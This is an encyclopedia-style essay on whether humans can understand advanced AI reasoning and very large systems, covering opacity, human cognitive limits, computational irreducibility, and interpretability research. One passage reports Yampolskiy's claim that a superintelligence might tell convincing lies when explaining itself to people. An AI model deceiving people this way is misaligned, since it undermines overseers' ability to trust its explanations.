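# Limits to human understanding of advanced AI reasoning and of very large systems

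## What it means to follow a process, and where human limits lie

Philosophers of science, psychologists and computer scientists study the limits of human understanding of complex systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the topic more pressing, because the most capable AI systems reach their answers through billions of small calculations that no programmer wrote out in advance. Supply chains and power grids raise a similar problem, since somebody understands each part but perhaps nobody can follow the whole. Some philosophers and scientists think that any sufficiently complex system is beyond human understanding. Others attribute the difficulty to poor tools and expect better ones to make the workings readable. Still others argue that people who can check a result don't need to follow the steps behind it.

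Part of the disagreement comes from the word "understand", which people use for at least four different activities.

### Predicting, checking, tracing and understanding

Baking bread shows how predicting, checking, tracing and understanding differ. A child who has watched the dough rise every Saturday predicts that it will rise again, without knowing what happens inside it. A customer who cuts the loaf open and finds it baked through has checked it without seeing the kitchen. A new trainee who writes down everything the baker does, in order, can trace the loaf back to the flour, but may not know what yeast is for or what a good loaf looks like. A chemist understands that dough rises because yeast feeds on sugars and gives off gas, which the dough traps. But without knowing the age of this yeast or the warmth of this kitchen, the chemist can't say whether today's loaf will rise, how the baker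 made it or how it turned out.

Prediction without understanding is common with AI. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper on efforts to read the inner workings of AI systems, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare a bare prediction to the word of an oracle, which a listener can believe only for outside reasons, such as the oracle's past record. Understanding is harder to define, and they tie it to compression. They hold that people understand a set of observations when they have an explanation that is shorter than the observations and lets them reproduce those observations or predict new ones. For example, one equation and the starting conditions can replace pages of a pendulum's recorded positions. They add that shortness alone is not enough, since it is far from obvious that a zip file gives anyone more understanding than the original file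 does.

A person can also trace a process perfectly without understanding it. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys repeats the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognize turbulence or temperature in it.

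### Opacity, and opacity to whom

Humphreys also gave the definitions that much of the later debate uses. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements that are relevant to knowing its result. It is essentially opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements.

Both definitions depend on the knower. A proof may be opaque to a student but clear to the teacher, and the student may come to understand it later. Even a process that is essentially opaque to human beings need not be so to a being with a larger memory or a longer life. A claim that a system is opaque is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to whom. What counts as "relevant" also depends on the knower. Humphreys points out that one reader of a proof may need a certain step as part of the justification, while another finds the same step too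 trivial to count. Philosophers have long had a similar argument about whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it in order to trust what it displays.

Humphreys holds that computer simulations are essentially opaque to people because they are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. "In practice" doesn't quite fit with "impossible, given the person's nature", since someone who lived for enough centuries could work through a simulation by hand. The obstacle is therefore partly human speed and lifespan. Humphreys also grants that if mathematicians found an exact solution to a model's equations, the opacity between that model and its application would disappear, so opacity that looks essential may depend on the current state of mathematics.

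Several philosophers have applied the idea to machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program extracts patterns from data. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that virtually every such system trained on large datasets is opaque in practice, because of the number of data points and connections, and opaque in principle, because the system forms its own model of the patterns. The first claim follows from size, but the second needs further support and is disputed. Humphreys later used the term "representational opacity" for neural networks, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains as nobody being able to tell how the network represents the thing it makes predictions about. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity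 of a network's predictions from the opacity of the training that produced the network, since a person might make progress in understanding one without understanding the other.

### How a language model computes

A language model is a program that continues text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The numbers pass through a stack of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, which sets how much that input counts, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as turning negative totals into zero. For example, a neuron with the inputs 3 and 2 and the weights 0.5 and −0.25 computes 1.5 − 0.5 and outputs 1. Another part of each layer, called attention, carries information from one token to another, so the numbers for "it" late in a sentence can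 include information about a noun near the start.

After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the whole model again to choose the next one. The model writes its chain of thought, the working before its answer, token by token in the same way. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps, over a vast amount of text, toward values that give better predictions, so nobody sets them by hand.

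*CWM* (2025), a technical paper on a language model for computer code, counts one multiplication and one addition for each weight. This count includes only the active weights, meaning those used to process a given token. Many large models contain groups of neurons called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The explainer *mixture of experts* gives the example of a model with about 235 billion weights, of which about 22 billion are active for any one token. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses 100 billion active weights as a cautious figure for estimating how much computation is needed.

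A model with 100 billion active weights performs about 200 billion operations to process one token. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need about 6,300 years to do the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* also cites usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models. In late 2025, the average request there had a prompt of about 5,400 tokens and an answer of about 600. All 6,000 tokens go through the network, so working through such an exchange with a model of this size would take the same person about 38 million years. This estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside attention, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts separately because they use no weights.

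A computer can record every one of these operations, so anyone who has a language model can obtain the trace of its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find it strange that researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number inside it, yet still do not understand the system. They describe this gap using three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr, which cover what a system computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries out that algorithm. For neural networks, people know essentially everything about the hardware level but do not know the algorithm.

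### What people can hold in mind

Psychologists have measured how much a person can take in, and the numbers are small.

For *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and three colleagues showed 30 academics bar graphs of invented data and asked them to complete sentences to match the graphs. In a simple problem, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. Harder problems added a third, fourth and fifth variable, each of which altered the effect of the others. The team chose such interactions because each variable's effect depends on all the rest, so a solver has to consider them together and cannot break the problem into smaller tasks. Each variable had only two values, and the crucial comparisons kept the amount of text and the number of bars the same, so that the difficulty came from the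 interaction itself.

*How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) describes a study in which 30 people solved problems using graphs of interacting variables. Their accuracy and speed fell markedly between three variables and four, and with five they did no better than chance. A typical remark about the four-variable problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." The study was small and used only one type of problem. But the participants were used to reading such graphs, so there is little reason to think that the general public would do better.

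Outside the laboratory, people get around the limit by grouping items together. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the study, gives the example of a baker who treats creaming butter, sugar and egg as one step. The psychologist Nelson Cowan measured the limit in such groups, known as chunks. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) defines a chunk as a set of items with strong links to one another and much weaker links to whatever else the person has in mind. Most readers see twelve items in the letters "fbicbsibmirs", but someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four to remember.

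George Miller's older and more famous estimate, from 1956, put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven chunks. Cowan collected experiments in which people had little chance to combine items into larger chunks, for example because the items came too fast or because the participants had to keep repeating a single word while they watched. In those experiments, people held three to five chunks on average, and individuals ranged from two to six. Not everyone accepts a single figure, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* says the definition and measurement of the limit are still debated. The difference between four and seven chunks hardly matters for following a computation with billions of steps.

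The size of a chunk matters much more. Cowan cites research on chess by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon, who found that expert players hold larger chunks than other players, but not more of them. Cowan sees no theoretical limit to how large a chunk can gradually grow in long-term memory. The four-item limit restricts how many chunks a person can hold in mind at once, but years of study can increase how much each chunk contains, so the limit cannot by itself make a system essentially opaque.

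Other research measures how fast people process information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) surveys almost a century of measurements and estimates the rate of human behavior at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The paper's main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. This is an order-of-magnitude figure, since estimates for other tasks include 4.9 bits a second for memorizing binary digits, 11.8 for inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded, 28 to 45 for reading, and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects at a glance. The senses take in around a billion bits a second, and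 nearly all of it goes unused. In a laboratory experiment, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) found a lower capacity of 3 to 4 bits a second for selecting and prioritizing information.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the figure of 10 leaves out the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, which would push the rate far higher. But Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include following a line of reasoning or a computation. Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measurements capture choices that show up in behavior. They do not rule out a faster underlying stream of plans or meanings, though nobody has measured one.

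Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. A hundred billion weights, stored at the common size of two bytes each, fill 200 gigabytes. Reading them at 10 bits a second would take about 5,000 years, unless patterns in the weights allowed a shorter summary.

### Four ways a process can exceed a person

These measurements, together with Weinberg's mountain of tape, suggest four separate obstacles to following a process: too many steps, too many parts interacting at once, unfamiliar concepts, and the lack of a short description. It is useful to distinguish them because each has a different remedy.

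A process can have too many steps for a person to follow even if each step is trivial. Anyone who can multiply and add can do any one of the 200 billion operations behind a token, but no one has time to do them all. A machine can do the work instead, or many people can divide it, although then no single person has followed the whole process.

Even a small problem can be too hard for a person to follow if too many of its parts interact. Halford's five-variable problems had few elements, yet experienced readers were reduced to guessing. More time helps little when the difficulty is keeping all the parts in mind at once. Grouping some of the parts helps if they really do behave as a unit, but the experimenters designed the problems to prevent this.

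A person may also lack the concepts needed to understand a process. A chess beginner sees separate pieces where a master sees one familiar pattern. A reader of Weinberg's tape who had never heard of temperature would have no reason to look for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that neural networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. The remedy is to teach people these concepts, if they can learn them.

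The last and most stubborn obstacle is that some things have no short description. A record of a million coin tosses has no pattern, so no concept or clever grouping can reduce it to something much shorter that still reproduces it. (Mathematicians call the length of the shortest program that produces an object its Kolmogorov complexity.) Experiments by the psychologist Jacob Feldman suggest that the length of the shortest description affects people even in far less extreme cases. *The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000) describes how Feldman showed people drawings of "amoebas" that differed in features such as the shape and size of the nucleus, and had them learn which ones belonged to a given species. The longer the shortest logical rule for membership, the harder people found the species to learn. Chater called the result important, but left open how far it extends beyond categories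 built from such simple features.

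## The view that complex reasoning must escape human understanding

The most detailed modern case for thinking that complex reasoning must escape human understanding comes from Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist. He argues that a process with a short, fully known rule can be almost as hard to understand as a million coin tosses, which have no short description because chance alone produced them. He also argues that AI systems owe much of their power to such rule-based processes. Other arguments for the same view start from the limits of the mind doing the explaining, or from the size of the system.

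### Computational irreducibility and Rule 30

A person can work out what day of the week it will be in 1,000 days without counting through them. The days of the week repeat every seven days, and 1,000 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 6, so it will be the same day of the week as six days from today. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn its outcome is to run it or do an equal amount of work.

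In *Can AI Solve Science*, Wolfram gives a general reason to expect many processes of this kind. Predicting a system is itself a computation. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, that computation is no more sophisticated than the system's own, so a predictor can't count on reaching the result in fewer steps than the system takes. The principle is a hypothesis, and it applies to AI predictors as much as to human ones.

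Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30. It is a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that all change color together, step by step, according to one rule. Each cell is black (1) or white (0). If a cell or its right-hand neighbor is black, the cell's next color is the opposite of its left-hand neighbor's. Otherwise, its next color is the same as its left-hand neighbor's. A single black cell develops like this:

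```
Step 0    0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
Step 1    0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
Step 2    0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
Step 3    0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
Step 4    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

At step 1, for example, the middle cell and both its neighbors are black. The middle cell therefore takes the opposite color to its left-hand neighbor and turns white at step 2.

The middle column, read downward, starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues to look random. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that it doesn't settle into a repeating pattern in the first billion steps. The column has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program generates it. But there seems to be no known way to get the color of the billionth cell without working through the rows above it.

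Nobody has proved that there is no such way. According to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, Wolfram offered $10,000 each for answers to three questions: whether the column ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and how much computation it takes to find a given cell. The third is the question of irreducibility. Even the question about repetition was still open in September 2026. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that the column can't end in an endless run of one color, but could not exclude any repeating pattern longer than one cell. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a very simple type of machine, which reads the binary digits of a step number and outputs the color of the middle cell at that step, would need at least 8,191 internal states.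 That excludes only the smallest shortcuts of this type, since 8,191 states is tiny by the standards of modern computers.

Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts that people miss. He trained one with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, to continue each pattern from its first half. The network continued the simple stretches correctly but was usually only roughly right in the complicated ones, where small errors grew. Testing one small network doesn't show what a better method might do, but the result is what one would expect from irreducibility.

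Irreducibility limits prediction, however, and prediction is only one of the things people mean by understanding. Anyone who has read Rule 30 knows why each cell has its color, and anyone who has an AI system can run it to find out what it will output. To argue from irreducibility that nobody can understand an AI, Wolfram also needs a claim about what training produces.

### Machine learning as finding what happens to work

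In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), Wolfram replaced neural networks with models simple enough to draw. One was a grid in which each position used one of two cellular automaton rules. The goal was a pattern that grew from a single black cell and survived for exactly 50 steps. To find one, a program switched the rule at a random position, ran the grid, and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

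This crude method succeeded easily, and different runs reached different solutions. A few were simple, but most were so tangled that Wolfram could not identify a mechanism in them. He saw the same thing when he trained grids to compute a mathematical function. He concludes that training searches through a huge range of complicated behavior until it finds a computation that "just happens to achieve the right results", rather than building a structured device. People can trace every step of that computation, but they will find no higher-level explanation of why those steps work.

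Wolfram thinks powerful systems can't avoid this opacity. If engineers want to predict what a system will do, they have to keep it reducible, which prevents it from making full use of computation. He doubts that machine learning could have had its successes under that constraint.

The experiments leave room for doubt about this. A person can solve the 50-step problem neatly by using the second rule at one well-chosen position, so the task did not require a tangled solution, though the random search tended to miss the neat one. Wolfram also tried a more careful method, in which the program tested every possible change and made the best one. On a survival problem like this, starting from a uniform grid, the method found a slow solution that he calls very "mechanical". Real neural networks learn by a calculus-based relative of this method, so the tangled results of random changes may be weak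 evidence about them. On the harder task of learning a function, however, the careful method usually got stuck. Wolfram also did not prove that the tangled grids were irreducible, but inferred it from how they looked.

Another of his results does support a trade-off between readability and size. When he used ordinary engineering to lay out grids for simple logical formulas, including the one behind Rule 30, the grids were readable but considerably larger than those the search had found. A readable solution may exist and still not be used because an unreadable one is smaller.

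Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, a newsletter essay on AI policy, uses Wolfram's argument to warn lawmakers that rules demanding perfect explanations from neural networks are unlikely to age well. It also connects the argument with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who studied markets and other orders that arise without a designer. Hayek also thought that some explanations are out of reach, but for a different reason, which concerns the explainer.

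### Hayek on whether a mind can explain itself

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), Hayek treats the mind as an apparatus that classifies things by responding to them in different ways. He argues, roughly, that to explain something completely, a mind must be able to tell apart all the states it can be in. An apparatus that can do this must be more complex than the thing it classifies, since it needs a separate response for each state as well as the machinery that does the sorting. Because nothing is more complex than itself, he concludes that no mind can fully explain itself or any other mind of the same complexity.

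The premise that a classifier must be more complex than what it classifies is false if taken literally. A thermostat sorts the states of a room into "too cold" and "warm enough", though the moving air in the room is vastly more complex than the thermostat. The premise is plausible only for an apparatus that registers every difference between states, so the conclusion applies only to explanations that leave nothing out.

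Hayek accepted this restriction. He distinguished explaining a particular event from explaining the principle behind events of its kind. A chemist, for example, can know why dough rises without knowing how today's loaf turned out. Hayek thought that people could learn the principle on which minds work, but not all the facts that led one person to do one thing at one moment. He even left open the possibility that people who knew the principle could build a machine that predicts what a brain will do, much as they build calculators for problems they can't solve unaided.

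The argument is also weaker when applied to AI than to self-knowledge. It concerns a single mind, but a thousand researchers with notebooks and computers are together more complex than any one of them. And it applies only to things at least as complex as whoever is explaining them. By common estimates, a human brain has around 100 trillion connections, about a thousand times as many as a model with 100 billion weights. If connections are the right measure of complexity, which is far from clear, such a model is simple enough for a brain to explain.

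### Yampolskiy's two claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy writes about AI systems that would far surpass any brain. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. It defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility of any human completely understanding any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. The two concepts overlap heavily, but unexplainability is meant to hold even when the explanation is for another AI.

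Yampolskiy's example of unexplainability is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A full explanation would list all hundred facts and all the weights, which amounts to a copy of the network. A useful explanation would mention only the one or two most important facts. But the other facts also contributed, and without them the decision might have been different, so the useful explanation is inaccurate. He also appeals to theorems about data compression and mathematical proof.

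His argument for incomprehensibility relies on differences in ability. Universities select students by test scores because some material is too hard for some people, and he sees no reason to think that the smartest human could understand the hardest ideas. "We are simply not smart enough to understand certain concepts," he writes. In his view, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would have to simplify its explanations for adults as adults do for small children, or tell convincing lies.

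Yampolskiy concludes that the more accurate an explanation is, the less comprehensible it is, and that no explanation can be both unless it is trivial. This claim is broader than his definitions, which cover only *certain* decisions, and one of his own examples contradicts it. He writes that a chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves. Such an explanation is accurate and nontrivial, and a good player can often follow it.

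The mortgage case is also less clear than it looks. Suppose an applicant has no income, and the network would reject anyone without an income whatever the other 99 facts were. Then "no income" is a complete and accurate explanation of this rejection, even though it leaves out nearly all of the network. For a borderline applicant, a dozen small factors might tip the balance, and no single sentence would do. How often decisions are of the one sort or the other is something researchers can measure, and no definition settles it. (Yampolskiy also cites the common observation that the most accurate prediction programs tend to be the hardest to interpret. That concerns the choice between programs, and doesn't show that an accurate explanation of a given program must be unreadable.)

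His claim is safest if limited to some decisions of some future systems. It would be surprising if people could understand every idea that any possible mind could use. But this doesn't show how common decisions beyond human understanding would be, or whether any present system makes them.

### The argument from complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) want to understand AI, but in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* they make a more practical case against the research program that tries to identify which neurons and circuits inside a network do which jobs. They compare neural networks to the weather, living bodies and minds, which all have huge numbers of parts with many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often can't even explain their own choices. For example,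 a driver may not be able to say why they took one parking space rather than the one beside it.

Their central argument is that if a short explanation could capture what an advanced model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. The model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is more than a billion times smaller.

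This is a reason to doubt that one short explanation could cover everything a model does, but it is less of a problem for narrower questions. No paragraph can summarize an encyclopedia, but a sentence is enough to explain how its articles are ordered or where a particular statement came from. Similarly, much of a model may consist of stored facts, which someone studying how it adds two numbers can ignore.

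The AI Frontiers article also lists a decade of disappointing results from attempts to interpret networks, and recommends working from the top down. Researchers would study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to detect or change traits such as honesty. The article therefore argues only against understanding networks through their small parts. It is the only argument in this section that includes a proposal for understanding AI. The proposal depends on large-scale regularities existing even where the small parts make no sense.

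### Simple laws above irreducible detail

That assumption is also the best reply to Wolfram. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office. After a few collisions, nobody can predict where any one molecule will go. Yet the air's pressure and temperature obey simple laws, and people knew some of these laws long before they knew about molecules.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for such laws in the family of 256 simple cellular automata that includes Rule 30. They divided the row into blocks of neighboring cells and gave each block a single color or symbol, discarding some detail. Then they searched for a new rule that would govern the blocks without error. Running the original automaton for several steps and then summarizing the row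 in blocks had to give exactly the same result as summarizing first and applying the new rule once.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row of cells into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbors are black now. A person can therefore predict, without running Rule 146, that a stretch of seven black blocks will shrink to five, then three, then one, and then disappear.

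Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, devised a much faster search and covered all blocks of up to seven cells, looking for new rules within the same family. They found no coarse descriptions for the remaining 16, and it is unknown whether larger blocks would help. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale.

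The number 240 makes the result sound stronger than it is. Rule 110 was, as far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew, the only one of the 256 rules that anyone had proved irreducible, and the simplest coarse description they found for it is useless because it makes every block white from the first step onward. It counts only blocks with the sequence 01010 as black, and that sequence can appear in Rule 110's starting row but never later. Rule 146 has an informative coarse description, but nobody had proved that it was irreducible. They had to construct a case with both properties by running Rule 110 and Rule 128 side by side and then ignoring Rule 110. Their work shows that irreducible detail and simple large-scale behavior can coexist, but not that any given system has a useful coarse description.

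Wolfram agrees that they can coexist. He holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", and that scientists find their laws in these pockets. Rule 30 has some. Its diagonals repeat in regular ways, and according to a note on the Wolfram Science website, 500,768 of the first million cells in its middle column are black, so about half of the next million will probably be black too. Neither regularity lets us predict the color of a particular cell in that column.

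For AI, he questions whether the pockets will be where people need them. Large networks show smooth, predictable curves during training, but these may reveal no more about how a network processes information than electrical readings from the scalp reveal about a thought. A heating engineer can safely ignore single molecules, but someone who relies on an AI system to approve loans or fly aircraft may care most about the one strange case that no general pattern covers. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that short explanations tend to drop these cases. They raise this as an objection to the search for mechanisms, but it also applies to their own remedy, because describing large-scale patterns leaves out exceptions too.

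## The view that opacity comes from poor tools and can be removed

Many researchers expect people to learn to read neural networks, much as scholars learned to read Egyptian hieroglyphs in the 1820s. The inscriptions had always had meaning, and scholars had only lacked a way to decipher them. The two main reasons to expect readable structure in a trained network concern how complex systems form and what a network needs to handle cases absent from its training data.

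### Why complex systems tend to have parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that most of the complex systems we encounter are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building has a single temperature.

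During those days, one thermometer per room is enough to follow what happens. An observer can study one room while ignoring the others, then study the rooms while ignoring the cubicles. Because a whole room can count as one chunk, the observer avoids the problem of too many interacting variables, which Halford's volunteers could not handle.

Simon granted that very few conceivable systems are like this. He used a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, to explain why so many real systems are. Their watches have 1,000 parts each. If the phone rings while Tempus is working, the unfinished watch falls to pieces and he starts again. Hora joins ten parts into a unit that holds together, then joins ten of these units into a larger one, and ten of the larger units into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

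Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of finishing a watch without interruption, or about 43 in a million. Hora has a 0.99¹⁰ chance of finishing a unit, or about 90%. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch, but he combined the probabilities wrongly. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of teaching notes from MIT, gives a corrected calculation. To join *k* parts, a watchmaker first joins *k* − 1 parts and then takes one more step, which has a 1% chance of sending him back to the start. If *S*ₖ is the average number of steps needed, then:

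*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + 1 + 0.01 × *S*ₖ

With *S*₀ = 0, this gives *S*ₖ = 100 × (1/0.99ᵏ − 1). Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps for his 1,000 parts. Hora must complete 111 units (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself) at about 10.6 steps each, or about 1,174 steps in total. Tempus therefore takes about 1,970 times as long.

Simon thought the same arithmetic applies wherever complex things arise by trial and error, as they do in nature. Systems with stable intermediate forms appear sooner, so they are the ones we find. They also tend to have short descriptions because they reuse a few kinds of parts. For example, living things build their enormous variety of proteins from twenty amino acids.

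The story explains why units hold together while something is being built. It doesn't show that they interact weakly afterward, and in a running watch each gear drives the next. Simon also raised the possibility that the world looks orderly because people fail to notice or understand the disorderly systems. Saltzer suggests the weather as a complex system without such a structure, and thinks meteorologists divide it into levels only to make their models manageable. He adds that a design made of separate parts may need more components, as Wolfram found when he laid out readable grids by hand.

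### Whether training produces separate parts

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps using gradient descent, a method that shifts each weight in whichever direction lowers the network's error. Stopping doesn't undo this work, since engineers can save the weights and resume later. The interruptions that ruined Tempus therefore don't penalize a tangled design here.

Another of Simon's examples is closer to gradient descent. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and opening it by blind trial takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial is right, it takes only about 500. Gradient descent also provides a signal about every weight. But the clicks help only because each dial has a correct setting regardless of the others, while gradient descent can make progress even when the best value of each weight depends on all the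 rest. Simon's argument therefore gives little reason to expect a trained network to have separate parts, and whether it does is a question for experiments.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its color. Each neuron's output across all positions also forms a picture, so people can see what that neuron contributes.

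The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 images at a time and chose which ones to breed. The site set no target, and a program randomly altered the networks behind the chosen images. For the second network, the team started with the same arrangement of neurons and random weights, then used gradient descent to make it copy the finished skull image.

In the bred network, the skull's symmetry appears in early layers, and different neurons correspond to its overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight alters the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the final layer. Changing a single weight only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this disorder a "fractured entangled representation", because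 the network uses several separate mechanisms for one idea, while unrelated mechanisms interfere with each other. The bred network's history is somewhat like that of Hora's watches, since each of its ancestors produced a complete picture that somebody chose to keep.

They suspect that large models have the same problem. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but each time it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. This suggests that it used different mechanisms to add different things. Larger models make fewer such mistakes, which may mean that the disorder is gone or only that it is hidden.

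Better training methods might remove it. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network alongside the first, to compress the first network's inner activity and then reconstruct it. They rewarded the first network for being easy to compress as well as for getting its answers right. When they had it draw a butterfly, the picture was nearly identical to that of an ordinarily trained network, but the patterns inside were visibly more regular. (They also allow that ordinary networks may be easier to read than researchers had assumed, as Nick Cammarata argued earlier in 2026.)

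Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found order without any such help. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial data from five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, every process produced a symbol, and the team gave each combination of five symbols its own token. The networks received only these tokens, not the separate symbols.

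A network can track the five processes separately with two numbers each, or ten in total. Tracking every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, so it had separated the processes almost completely. The team then replaced some tokens with random ones, so treating the processes separately now lost useful information. The networks still started with about ten dimensions and, when there was a lot of noise, expanded to more only later in training.

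The networks do seem to tend to form separate parts, except when this would reduce accuracy. The skull experiment may have turned out differently because its network was trained on every pixel and never had to handle a new case, whereas these networks had to predict sequences from a range far too large to memorize. However, the team built the data from distinct parts, and human language may not divide so cleanly.

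The parts that researchers find could also be artifacts of their tools. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tested this for the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features. Larger versions of the tool can list more features. In two large models that turn text into numbers, about 70% of the features found by a version with about 4,000 slots reappeared in all five larger versions, which had up to 131,000. Most of these features therefore don't seem to depend on the tool's size, although the other 30% were missing from at least one larger version.

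### From handling new cases to having an explanation

The second reason for optimism is that a network that handles new cases must have picked up regularities in its training data. Similarly, a student who can answer new arithmetic questions must have learned to add, not just memorized the answers to last year's exam. Regularities allow a shorter description of what the network does, just as "add the two numbers" replaces an endless table of sums. If the shorter description still reproduces the network's behavior, it could serve as an explanation.

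Sheppard and colleagues observed the first part of this in a small transformer they trained to do division in a form of clock arithmetic with 97 numbers instead of 12. Within 1,000 steps, it could answer at least 99% of its training problems, but it got almost none of the others right for tens of thousands more steps. Meanwhile, regular patterns were gradually forming inside it, and after about 79,000 steps it could answer the other problems too. When the team added the second network, which rewards compressible activity, the transformer typically needed less than a tenth as many steps. In this task, at least, regular inner structure and the ability to handle new cases went together.

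There is also a mathematical reason to expect learning to favor simple solutions. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a result by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe about Bayesian learning, an idealized method that considers all possible settings of the weights and favors those that fit the data. For *n* examples, a solution with average error *L* and complexity λ has a cost of roughly:

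*n* × *L* + λ × log *n*

The method favors the solution with the lowest score, which combines error and complexity. Suppose that a simple solution has an error of 0.11 and a complexity of 10, while a more accurate one has an error of 0.10 and a complexity of 50. With 1,000 examples, their scores are about 179 and 445, so the method favors the simple solution. With 100,000 examples, the scores are about 11,115 and 10,576, and it favors the more accurate one because the better fit now outweighs the added complexity.

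The theorem doesn't cover gradient descent, although researchers have found it a useful guide to real training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also warn that the simple solution may not be the one the designers wanted, since two networks can do equally well on the training examples in quite different ways and then behave differently on other inputs. They expect the learned algorithms to be messier than ordinary programs, more like a collection of partial programs and rules of thumb.

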